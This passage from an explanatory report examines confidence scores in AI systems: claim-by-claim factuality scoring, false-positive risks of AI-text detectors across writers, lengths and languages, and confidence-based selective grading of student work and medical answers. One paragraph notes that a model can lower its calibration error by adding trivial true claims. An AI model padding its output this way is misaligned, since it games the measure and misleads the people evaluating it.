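On general questions, the second and third stages improved all three measures. On biographies, the share of true claims rose by 20 percentage points over the untrained model, but ranking became slightly worse and calibration clearly worse. The first stage caused this decline by teaching the model to state confidence scores that were far too high, and the later stages reversed most of it. The untrained model's scores come from token probabilities. Liu and Wang attribute its good calibration to uniformly low confidence in mostly false claims. That may explain its low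 ECE, but not why it also ranked claims better.

The paper's headline gain of 39.9% on biographies is a relative increase over a rival training method. That method's claims were true 47.1% of the time, so the gain is about 19 percentage points. The AUROC of 0.676 is still modest. Given one true claim and one false claim, a reader who chose the one with the higher confidence score would be wrong about a third of the time.

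### Style, argument and omissions

Claim-by-claim scoring needs statements that a source can confirm or contradict. A source can't settle whether a sentence is clumsy or a joke is funny, so there is no outcome to compare with a probability. A panel of readers could provide an outcome by judging the writing. For example, a model could predict that 80% of editors will prefer its second draft, but the score would measure how well it predicts the panel's taste.

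Arguments are harder to assess because splitting a text into claims removes the links between them. "Velin moved to Zurich in 1938" and "Velin stopped publishing in 1939" may both be true even if the text wrongly implies that the move ended her career. A tester can add the causal link as a further claim, but sources often don't settle whether one event caused another, and whether a whole argument is convincing depends on more than its separate steps.

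Confidence scores for individual claims don't measure omissions, because a missing claim has no score. If Velin had faked her most famous discovery, a biography that left this out could still consist entirely of true claims with perfect confidence scores. Comparing the text with a list of facts it should include, like the one in each UNCLE question, measures completeness separately. Liu and Wang used such lists to check how much CURE leaves out, and found that raising the confidence threshold makes the remaining claims more accurate but drops more of the listed facts.

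A model can also improve its results by adding obvious claims. If Velin's biography included four more true claims, such as that Graz is in Austria, each with a confidence of 1, its ECE would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, even though it would still contain the false birth year with a confidence of 0.9. Testers can limit this by removing trivial claims before scoring or by giving every model the same list of facts to cover.

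## Detectors of AI-written text and the risk of false accusation

Some tools score whether AI wrote a text rather than whether the text is true. Suppose a teacher pastes a student's essay into a detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". According to *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), this number could be the probability that an AI system wrote the essay, the share of its sentences that look machine-written, the essay's rank among some reference texts, or a raw model score rescaled to look like a percentage. Only the first is a confidence score, but most readers will assume the number is one.

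Even a score that is a true probability is correct only for a particular mix of human and AI texts. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for mathematical papers, computes expected calibration error after weighting AI and human texts equally. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on such a mix, a score of 98% means the odds are 49 to 1 that the text is AI-written. In a class where one essay in ten is AI-written, the odds before running the detector are 1 to 9, so the same score gives odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. If only one essay in a hundred is AI-written, the probability is 33%.

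A detector with a low expected calibration error (ECE) on a benchmark may still give unreliable confidence scores in a classroom. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs between 0.000 and 0.033 for three detectors on DetectRL, a standard benchmark. These figures apply to the kinds of text in the benchmark. On unfamiliar human-written text, detectors can be overconfident that AI wrote it. *SnapJudge* reports reducing this problem but not eliminating it.

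### What a flag is worth

Many users see only a flag, which appears when the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well flags work. The detection rate $D$ is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate $F$ is the share of human-written texts that it flags. If a fraction $\pi$ of all texts is AI-written, then

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

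If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with a detection rate of 59% and a false-positive rate of 5% will flag 59 AI-written essays and 45 human-written ones. A flagged essay therefore has only a 57% chance of being AI-written, despite the low false-positive rate.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% |
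| 100 | 59 | 45 | 57% |
| 500 | 295 | 25 | 92% |

A better detector has the same problem. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case, an accusation needs at least a 90% chance of being right, and both 16% and 57% are far below that. A flag can still be a reason to look for better evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation in which the student explains the argument.

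### Why scores spread out on short texts

The false-positive rate depends on the length of the text. Janga and Zhan studied this in *How Short Is Too Short?* (November 2026), using detectors that give every token a number, such as how predictable it is to a language model, and average the numbers over the text. An average over few tokens varies more, just as the share of heads varies more in 10 coin tosses than in 200. Scores for short human texts therefore spread further, and more of them cross a fixed threshold by chance.

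The spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the length. If a threshold wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of human texts that are $n_0$ tokens long, its false-positive rate at $n$ tokens is

$$F(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right).$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the threshold's distance above the average human score, in standard deviations, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$. For a false positive rate of 1%, the distance is 2.33. At a quarter of the length, the standard deviation doubles, so the same threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the average and about 12.2% of human texts exceed it. At half the length, 5.0% do.

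This form of the formula assumes that the average score of human texts is the same at every length. That held for Binoculars, a detector that compares how well two related language models predict a text. Log-likelihood, a detector that uses the average log probability of the tokens under one model, did not meet this assumption. Its average for human texts fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, probably because the model has little context for predicting the first few words. Lower scores count as more human, so a threshold set on long texts flags very few short ones, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

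Janga and Zhan tested both detectors, and a third called log-rank, on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The AI texts came from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The target false-positive rate was 5%. In the table, the false-positive columns use one threshold set at 200 tokens, while the detection columns use a separate threshold for each length.

| Tokens | False positives, Binoculars | False positives, log-likelihood | Detection, Binoculars | Detection, log-likelihood |
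|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

The formula predicts a rate of 36% for Binoculars at 10 tokens, somewhat above the measured 29.4%. At 100 tokens it predicts 12.2%, well below the measured 19.1%. Length may not be the only cause of the drift, because the mix of texts also changed. News made up a third of the passages at the shorter lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few articles were long enough.

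### A threshold for each length, or no verdict

The remedy is to sort texts into bins by length and use conformal calibration within each bin. The detector compares a new text's score with the scores of $m$ human-written passages of similar length and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of human passages that score at least as high}}{m+1}.$$

The detector flags the text if $p$ is at most 0.05. With 999 human passages, that happens when at most 49 of them score as high as the new text or higher. Janga and Zhan credit earlier work with the idea of separate thresholds by length. They add the analysis of short texts and a rule for withholding verdicts.

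Across 300 random divisions of the data, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.1% for every detector at every length. In a single division it could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%, and it was less predictable with small calibration sets. With 100 human passages of 50 tokens for calibration, the rate ranged from about 2% to 10%, whereas with 1,500 it stayed between 4% and 6%. A school that calibrates a detector on 100 old essays can therefore end up with twice the false-positive rate it wanted.

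A correct false-positive rate doesn't make a detector useful. At 10 tokens, log-likelihood flagged 3.7% of the AI texts and 4.8% of the human ones, so a flag was slight evidence that a person had written the text. To handle such cases, the abstention rule uses an estimate of each bin's detection rate on passages known to be AI-written. If even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below a chosen minimum, the system returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in that bin. The decision doesn't depend on the new text's own score, so it doesn't change the false-positive rate among the texts that still get a verdict.

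No detector reached 80% detection at any length, so the system never gives a verdict with that minimum. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualifies, and with 30%, all three detectors qualify at 200 tokens. Using the upper end of the interval is lenient, so an institution worried about weak evidence could require the lower end to pass instead, although the difference is small with samples this large.

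Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI texts. This estimate is rough because it assumes that average scores don't change with length, and in their data they did. The detectors rely on old language models (GPT-2 and Falcon-7B), and the study included no commercial detectors. Binoculars had the best average detection rate, 59%, but it caught 85% of the AI-written product reviews and only 34% of the encyclopedic passages.

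### Which writers get flagged by mistake

The best-known evidence of unfairness is from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two were flagged by none, as Schnell recounts. Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to the smaller vocabulary that people often use in a second language, which makes their text more predictable. Several early detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI.

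The two groups also differed in age, topic and type of assignment, so the gap may not be entirely due to language. Later studies have had mixed results. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested three kinds of detector on Czech essays and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The non-native writers' essays were less predictable than those of native pupils, probably because Czech has complicated word endings and language models give mistakes in them a low probability. Genre mattered far more than whether the writer was a native speaker. The simplest of the three detectors, trained mainly on newspapers, magazines and books, wrongly flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of comparable native ones, but 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021.

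Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 academic texts by non-native English speakers, before and after a professional editor had corrected each one. This avoided comparing different groups of writers. On texts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A rate near 100% mainly shows that the default threshold doesn't suit academic prose. Editing lowered the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from about 17% to 8%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%. A bias found in one detector therefore can't be assumed in another.

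Differences between groups can also be small. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared posts from autism forums on Reddit with posts from general forums, using a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for its GPT-2 model. The detector flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the general forum posts. Shorter posts were flagged more often, and the autism forums had shorter posts, so the researchers repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%, or five extra flags per thousand posts. The researchers had to guess who was autistic based on the forum, so the measured gap may understate a real difference.

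The worst recent results come from using detectors on a language they were not built for. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five public English-trained detectors on Kazakh texts written before ChatGPT's release. Of these, TMR flagged 81.4% of all human passages as AI-written, and Desklib flagged 79.6% of student reports and essays. Fakespot flagged 25.5% of full passages and 87.6% of 50-word excerpts. If 5% of submissions were AI-written, 93% of Fakespot's flags and 97% of TMR's would be false.

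Recalibration couldn't fix these detectors because they barely separated human text from AI text. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI texts. By contrast, a detector that Ozaman trained on Kazakh ranked AI texts above human ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages and 24.4% of 50-word excerpts. One reason was that the AI texts in its training data were shorter, so it had learned to associate short texts with AI. Resetting the threshold using 391 other human passages cut false flags on full passages from 7.6% to 0.8%, and the detector still caught 98.8% of texts from the AI models it had trained on.

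These rates describe web pages more than student work. When Ozaman checked a sample of the human passages, about a third had defects such as missing text, and some read like machine translations. But Ozaman also checked two detectors on the 33 passages that were sound, and Fakespot still flagged 9 of them and TMR flagged 28.

### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Commercial detectors did much better in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, September 2026). The data cover nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants from 2020 to 2022 wrote before ChatGPT's release or within a day of it, so almost any flag on their essays is a mistake. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly rates of these flags for GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1.

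| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

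GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or a mixture, and picks the most probable label. Suppose it gives an essay 45% for "mixed", 40% for "human" and 15% for "AI". It then labels the essay "mixed" with low confidence, even though the estimated probability that a person wrote all of it is almost as high. A university would accuse the applicant if it counted every "mixed" label, but not if it counted only confident "AI" labels. Counting "mixed" labels and counting low-confidence labels both work like lowering the threshold, and together they raised the false-positive rate per essay from 0.1% to 1.4% in 2020.

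Checking several essays by the same person raises the risk further. If each essay independently has a 1.4% chance of being falsely flagged, an applicant with five essays has a $1 - 0.986^5 = 6.8\%$ chance of at least one false flag. The actual figure for 2020 was 6.4%, which suggests that the false flags were spread across applicants rather than concentrated on a few.

Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is reassuring, but fewer than 1% of applicants were falsely flagged at their main setting, so a moderate difference between groups would be hard to detect. The applicants were also competing for a selective graduate programme and may write better English than many students.

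AI use was so common by 2025 that most flags were probably correct. At its strictest setting, GPTZero flagged 29.4% of essays that year. If its false-positive rate was still no higher than 0.3%, at most about one flag in a hundred was false. A flag from the same detector would be much weaker evidence in a class where hardly anyone used AI.

Whether labelling a review "AI-polished" amounts to an accusation depends on the conference's rules. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that sorts reviews of scientific papers into human-written, human-written but AI-polished, and fully AI-written. It labelled only 0.66% of human reviews as AI-written, but 35.4% as AI-polished. A conference that relied on it would wrongly accuse very few reviewers if it allowed polishing, but more than a third of reviewers who used no AI if it banned all AI help. The researchers suggest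 sending reviews with a confidence below 0.80 to a person. With that threshold, the detector classified 79% of reviews itself, with an accuracy of 94.7%. Its confidence averaged 0.91 for right answers and 0.72 for wrong ones. This gap is evidence of discrimination rather than calibration, although the researchers cite it as a reason to call the scores well calibrated.

Detectors can also disagree about how much AI text there is. Sem-Detect labelled 5% of reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, as fully AI-written. Another detector, EditLens, labelled 24%, and the true share is unknown.

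### How an average rate can fail one group

Suppose a detector has an average false-positive rate of 5% across a university's students. If the rate is 2% for nine-tenths of them, it must be 32% for the remaining tenth, because 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. The 5% average is correct, but it would mislead anyone judging an accusation against a student in the smaller group.

Conformal calibration can still leave some kinds of writing with a high false-positive rate, because it guarantees only the average rate. In the study by Janga and Zhan, the log-likelihood threshold for 50 tokens had a false-positive rate of 4.9% overall, but 13.2% on encyclopedia passages and 0.8% on news passages. Encyclopedia prose is probably more predictable, so more of it scores above a shared threshold. Someone who writes in that style couldn't tell from the average that they are more likely to be falsely flagged.

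Setting a separate threshold for each group solves the problem only where the groups are known and each has enough human-written texts to set it. A university could do this for laboratory reports and history essays. Doing so is harder for autistic students or second-language writers, because the university may not be able to identify them, and a student can belong to several groups at once. Separate thresholds also equalise only the false-positive rate. If a group's own writing closely resembles AI text, its threshold has to be so high that the detector catches little AI use in that group.

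### New AI models and several detectors at once

A detector's flags can become less trustworthy even when its false-positive rate stays the same. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on these texts and set every threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. In 18 of 20 cases, detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites by its next one. But they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models.

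If 100 of 1,000 abstracts are AI-rewritten, a detector that catches 99% of the rewrites and flags 1% of the human-written abstracts produces 99 correct flags and 9 false ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. If all the AI users switch to a model whose rewrites the detector catches only 3.8% of the time, it produces about 4 correct flags and still 9 false ones. The share of correct flags falls to 30%, even though the detector still flags only 1% of human-written abstracts.

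False positives become more common when a system trains one detector for each AI model and flags a text if any of them does. With 23 detectors, each set to a 1% false-positive rate, this approach flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, the rate would have been $1 - 0.99^{23} = 20.6\%$, so some of them made the same mistakes. With 100 rewrites among 1,000 abstracts, there would be about 107 false flags and at most 100 correct ones. Trying several detectors on one essay and believing the most alarming result raises the risk of a false accusation in the same way.

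A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Keeping the 23 detectors and setting their thresholds jointly was a better compromise. This reduced false flags to about the single detector's level, and the system missed one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

Pangram, which some journals and conferences use to screen submissions, trades many misses for very few false flags. In September 2026, its version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of AI rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Even in the worst case, 100 Muse-Glimmer rewrites among 1,000 abstracts would lead to about 20 correct flags and, on average, 0.2 false ones, or about one false flag at the upper end of the confidence interval for the false-positive rate (0.11%). For someone facing an accusation,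 a very low false-positive rate therefore matters more than a high detection rate, provided the false-positive rate was measured on writing like theirs.

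## Automated grading of student answers and essays

Some schools and exam boards use AI to grade students' work, and confidence scores can help them decide which grades a person should check. In selective grading, the AI grades every answer, keeps the grades whose confidence reaches a threshold, and passes the rest to a teacher.

Texas used this approach for its state tests in spring 2024. An automated engine scores the written answers first, and at least 25% then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, the Texas Tribune (2024) reported. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* found that the engine did poorly on the answers it had marked as low-confidence, so its confidence scores were of some use in separating answers it scored well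 from those it scored badly. Dallas schools had thousands of tests rescored, and about a third of the scores went up, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A district will probably pick tests it thinks were scored too low, so that fraction isn't the engine's error rate.

### One rubric item at a time

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (March 2026), Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues tested whether open language models can identify which of their own grades are reliable. Each model was given a question, a student's answer and one rubric item, such as a fact the answer should mention, and judged yes or no whether the answer satisfied the item. The answers came from RiceChem (long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (short science answers) and Beetle (answers of about ten words on electrical circuits). The small models were Llama 3.1 8B,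 Qwen3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B. The large ones were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and two versions of Qwen3 80B.

The researchers computed three confidence scores for each verdict:

- For verbalised confidence, the model states a whole number $c$ from 1 to 10, which becomes $(c-1)/9$. A 9 therefore counts as 0.89.
- For agreement between samples, the model grades the answer five times, and the score is the share of votes for the majority verdict. With two possible verdicts, it can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.
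- For token probability, the researchers take the 20 likeliest tokens at the point where the model writes its verdict. They add up the probabilities of all variants of the verdict it gave, such as "yes" and "Yes".

Verbalised confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. It also needs only one run of the model, while agreement needs five. But all three methods were badly overconfident. Of the agreement scores, 89.5% were 1, 6.1% were 0.8 and 4.5% were 0.6, which gives a mean of about 0.97. The verdicts were right about 74% of the time, and the gap of 0.23 between mean confidence and accuracy accounts for all of agreement's ECE.

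Verbalised confidence looks worse when measured by Brier score. A grader that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer would have had a better Brier score than the average in all 18 combinations of dataset, model size and method. Among the large models' verbalised scores, only those of GPT-OSS-120B beat this baseline, narrowly and on two of the three datasets.

The table gives averages for each group of models. ECE and AUROC are for verbalised confidence, and the last three columns show the share of verdicts that could be left to the machine with an error rate of at most 10%.

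| Answers and models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Kept, verbalised | Kept, agreement | Kept, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, small | 72.4% | 0.162 | 0.593 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| RiceChem, large | 74.2% | 0.150 | 0.612 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank, small | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.588 | 9.4% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| SciEntsBank, large | 78.3% | 0.121 | 0.639 | 31.0% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
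| Beetle, small | 69.9% | 0.221 | 0.570 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Beetle, large | 73.5% | 0.156 | 0.635 | 16.6% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

### Why the machine can keep so few grades

Discrimination was weak throughout, and 86% of the pooled verbalised confidence and token probability scores exceeded 0.8. For verbalised confidence, that means a rating of 9 or 10. A teacher who checked only the grades with scores below 0.8 would therefore review few of them and probably miss most of the errors.

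Agreement between samples was useless at a 10% error limit because too many unanimous verdicts were wrong. These verdicts all have the same score, so a threshold keeps either all of them or none. Even if every non-unanimous verdict had been wrong, about 17% of the unanimous ones would have been wrong too. More samples could split this group, since a model that reverses its verdict one time in ten will still give the same verdict in all five samples 59% of the time.

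Recalibration wouldn't solve the problem, because methods such as temperature scaling don't change how the verdicts rank by confidence. On RiceChem, most corrected scores would be near 0.75. Those scores would be well calibrated, but they wouldn't help a teacher choose which grades to check.

The model with the lowest ECE isn't necessarily the best for this job either. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average ECE for verbalised confidence, 0.100, but on SciEntsBank it could keep only about 20% of its verdicts at the 10% limit, well below the large models' average of 31%. At a 5% limit, Llama 3.3 70B had the best result, 19.5% on SciEntsBank, although its AUROC there was the lowest of the four large models. Results under a strict limit depend only on the answers with the highest confidence scores, while ECE and AUROC depend on all the answers.

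Even a 10% error limit is lenient when a grade combines several verdicts. RiceChem has 27 rubric items for four questions, or about seven per question. If each verdict independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

### What a teacher's own grades can add

In May 2026, Cong, Hahn and colleagues found a different order in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*. They had GPT-OSS-20B grade 4,562 answers from SciEntsBank as correct or incorrect. They recalibrated each kind of score using human grades for a tenth of the answers, then tested the scores on the rest.

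| Score after recalibration | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.029 | 0.186 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.051 | 0.194 |
| Token probability | 0.096 | 0.218 |
| Combined score | 0.044 | 0.138 |

Agreement now did better than verbalised confidence. This only partly contradicts the March study, where agreement's main weakness was general overconfidence, which recalibration removes. The two studies' ECEs also aren't directly comparable, because Cong and colleagues score the probability that the student's answer is correct. In their scoring, 90% confidence in the verdict "incorrect" becomes 0.1. Token probability came last on average in both studies.

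The combined score uses all three signals, along with the length of the answer and a measure of how much human grades vary among similar answers. Rejecting the 40% of verdicts with the lowest combined scores raised accuracy from 70.4% to about 90%. That is far more useful than anything the small models achieved in March, but the method was trained on about 456 graded answers from the same pool. A teacher with a class of 30 wouldn't have that many, though an exam board with thousands of answers would.

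Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) rely on human grades even more in *CHiL(L)Grader*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on thousands of graded answers, recalibrated it, and retrained it on corrections to the grades it had passed on. They report that it can grade 35–65% of answers at expert level, which they define as a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical grades, and it penalises errors by the square of their size.

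The detailed results only partly support the claim. The kept grades reached 0.88 on a data-mining course and 0.84 in one setting on engineering questions, but only 0.76, 0.41 and 0.72 in three successive rounds on SciEntsBank. The data-mining figure is based on about 46 answers. The corrections came from existing grades, so no teachers took part.

### Confidence in a mark out of 100

Stated confidence was even less informative for whole assignments, although the models were newer. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities in March 2026. They checked the confidence scores on 153 of these, using 27 prompts. Each model gave nearly the same confidence score every time, averaging 60 for Claude, 77 for GPT and 88 for Gemini.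 Claude's confidence did not correlate with the size of its errors, and the other two models were slightly more confident when their errors were larger.

Such a score is also ambiguous, since it could be the probability of matching the human mark exactly, coming within three marks, or choosing the right degree class. In the main test, Claude did these 16%, 32% and 42% of the time, so a confidence of 60% was too high under all three interpretations.

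At the lowest randomness setting, each model gave almost the same marks across five runs, so repeated marking wouldn't have exposed the errors. Comparing different models helped little because they made similar mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent.

### A set of plausible grades

A model can also return a set of plausible grades instead of one grade with a confidence score. Karim, Wang and Yuan did this in *Beyond the Score* (September 2025) with conformal calibration, the method that produced the lists of diagnoses described earlier. They trained small open models to give a probability to every possible grade. Then they used held-out essays with known grades to choose the minimum probability a grade needs to enter the set, so that about 90% of sets contain the true grade. If that cut-off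 is 15% and a model gives an essay 45% for grade 8, 30% for 9, 17% for 7 and less than 15% for every other grade, the set is 7, 8 and 9.

| Essays | Model | Exact grade right | Set contains true grade | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (11 grades) | Llama 2 7B | 54% | 91% | 2.74 |
| ASAP (11 grades) | Llama 3 8B | 54% | 91% | 2.81 |
| ASAP (11 grades) | Qwen2.5 3B | 50% | 91% | 3.51 |
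| TOEFL11 (3 bands) | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 89% | 1.29 |
| TOEFL11 (3 bands) | Qwen2.5 3B | 77% | 89% | 1.32 |
| Cambridge FCE (3 bands) | Llama 3 8B | 66% | 88% | 1.74 |
| Cambridge FCE (3 bands) | Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 95% | 2.30 |

On ASAP, a set of essays by secondary-school students, the best model narrowed 11 possible grades to about 2.7. Its single best guess is wrong almost half the time, so sets of this size reflect its uncertainty. On the Cambridge essays, Qwen's sets contained 2.3 of the three bands on average, which rules out very little. Karim and colleagues write that the share of sets containing the true grade was within one percentage point of 90% on every dataset, but the two Cambridge results were 88% and 95%. With only 373 essays each for calibration and testing, chance alone can easily move the rate by two points.

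The 90% guarantee can fail when the topic is new or the group of students is different. Even without such a change, it holds only on average. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes that conformal prediction methods can't generally guarantee the rate for each individual case.

For selective grading, Karim and colleagues suggest treating a set with one grade as highly certain and sending larger sets to a person. On TOEFL11, the average set size of 1.29 means that at least 71% of essays got a single band, provided that no set was empty. The sets missed the true band 11% of the time. If all the misses were among the single-band sets, up to 15% of the automatic grades would be wrong, even though the method's guaranteed error rate is about 10% overall. Karim and colleagues don't report the error rate for single-grade sets, so a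 school would need to measure it separately.

### When human graders disagree

In all these results, the grade counted as correct is a human one, and another grader might have given a different grade. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), trained raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria for economics answers. The review *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) notes that such differences between people may partly explain low agreement between models and people.

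Disagreement among human graders limits how accurate an automated grader can appear. Suppose a panel's consensus defines the correct grade, and each teacher matches it 90% of the time. An automated grader that always matched the consensus would appear only 90% accurate when tested against one teacher. If it reported 99% confidence, it would appear overconfident by nine points, although measured against the consensus it would be underconfident by one point.

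A common remedy is to use more graders. For the private datasets in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded each answer and a third settled any disagreement. This makes the label more reliable but hides which answers the experts disagreed on. Where several teachers have graded the same answer, a better target for the confidence score may be the share of teachers who would award the point. A score of 0.7 would then mean that seven in ten teachers would award it, and testers could compute the Brier score against each teacher's verdict.

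Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, compared machine grades with the range of grades that human graders gave. They used agreement between samples to choose which of 46 students' answers people should regrade. When they combined three small models, 70–90% of students' grades fell within the human range. This standard allows for reasonable differences of opinion, but it is easier to meet when the human graders disagree more. The researchers suggest that models like GPT-5 might make human review unnecessary, but Corsi and colleagues' results with the newer GPT-5.4 are evidence against that for long assignments.

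### Errors near the pass mark

How much a grading error matters depends on where it falls on the scale. Raising an essay from 10 to 11 may change little, but raising one from 6 to 7 turns a fail into a pass if the pass mark is 7. Using confidence in the exact grade to choose which essays a teacher reviews can therefore select the wrong ones.

| Essay | Probability of each grade | Confidence in likeliest grade | Chance that "pass" is wrong |
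|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9: 20%, 10: 50%, 11: 30% | 0.5 | 0% |
| B | 6: 20%, 7: 80% | 0.8 | 20% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the machine would keep its grade for B and send A to a teacher, although only B's pass or fail result is in doubt. If a wrong pass or fail is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the machine should grade an essay alone only when the estimated probability that its pass or fail is correct is at least 95%. Sets of grades make the doubt easier to see, because B's set includes grades on both sides of the pass mark and A's doesn't. But the 90% guarantee may not hold for essays near the pass mark, so a school should measure the error rate for those essays separately.

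The usual measures, such as quadratic weighted kappa, count a one-grade error the same at the pass mark as anywhere else. Li and colleagues compared 14 ways of measuring disagreement between five repeated grades, using 14 models, including GPT-5. Entropy of the votes, which is high when they are spread evenly over several grades, did best on average. It ignores the distance between grades, so votes of 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 get the same uncertainty score as votes of 3, 3, 3, 0, 0. The researchers therefore also tested whether larger errors got higher uncertainty, and entropy still ranked first. The ranking of the methods varied more between questions than between models, so a school can't assume that a method that works for one question will work for another.

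On the British assignments, the models tended to give marks near 61, whatever the quality of the work. They overmarked assignments below 50 by 11.6 points on average and undermarked those at 70 or above by 11.9. The pass mark is 40, so overmarking by 11.6 points would turn a fail at 35 into a clear pass. The models' confidence scores were nearly constant, so a marker could not use them to find such errors.

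## Language models answering medical questions

Medical exam questions have an official answer key, which avoids the disagreements between human graders that complicate essay marking. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing exam questions, each worded three ways. Average confidence across the models was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The gap was under six points for every model, so the scores would have been little help to a doctor trying to spot mistakes.

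### Six models and twenty specialties

In June 2026, Boie, Reis and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin published *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, a similar test of mostly newer models. They tested each model on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties.

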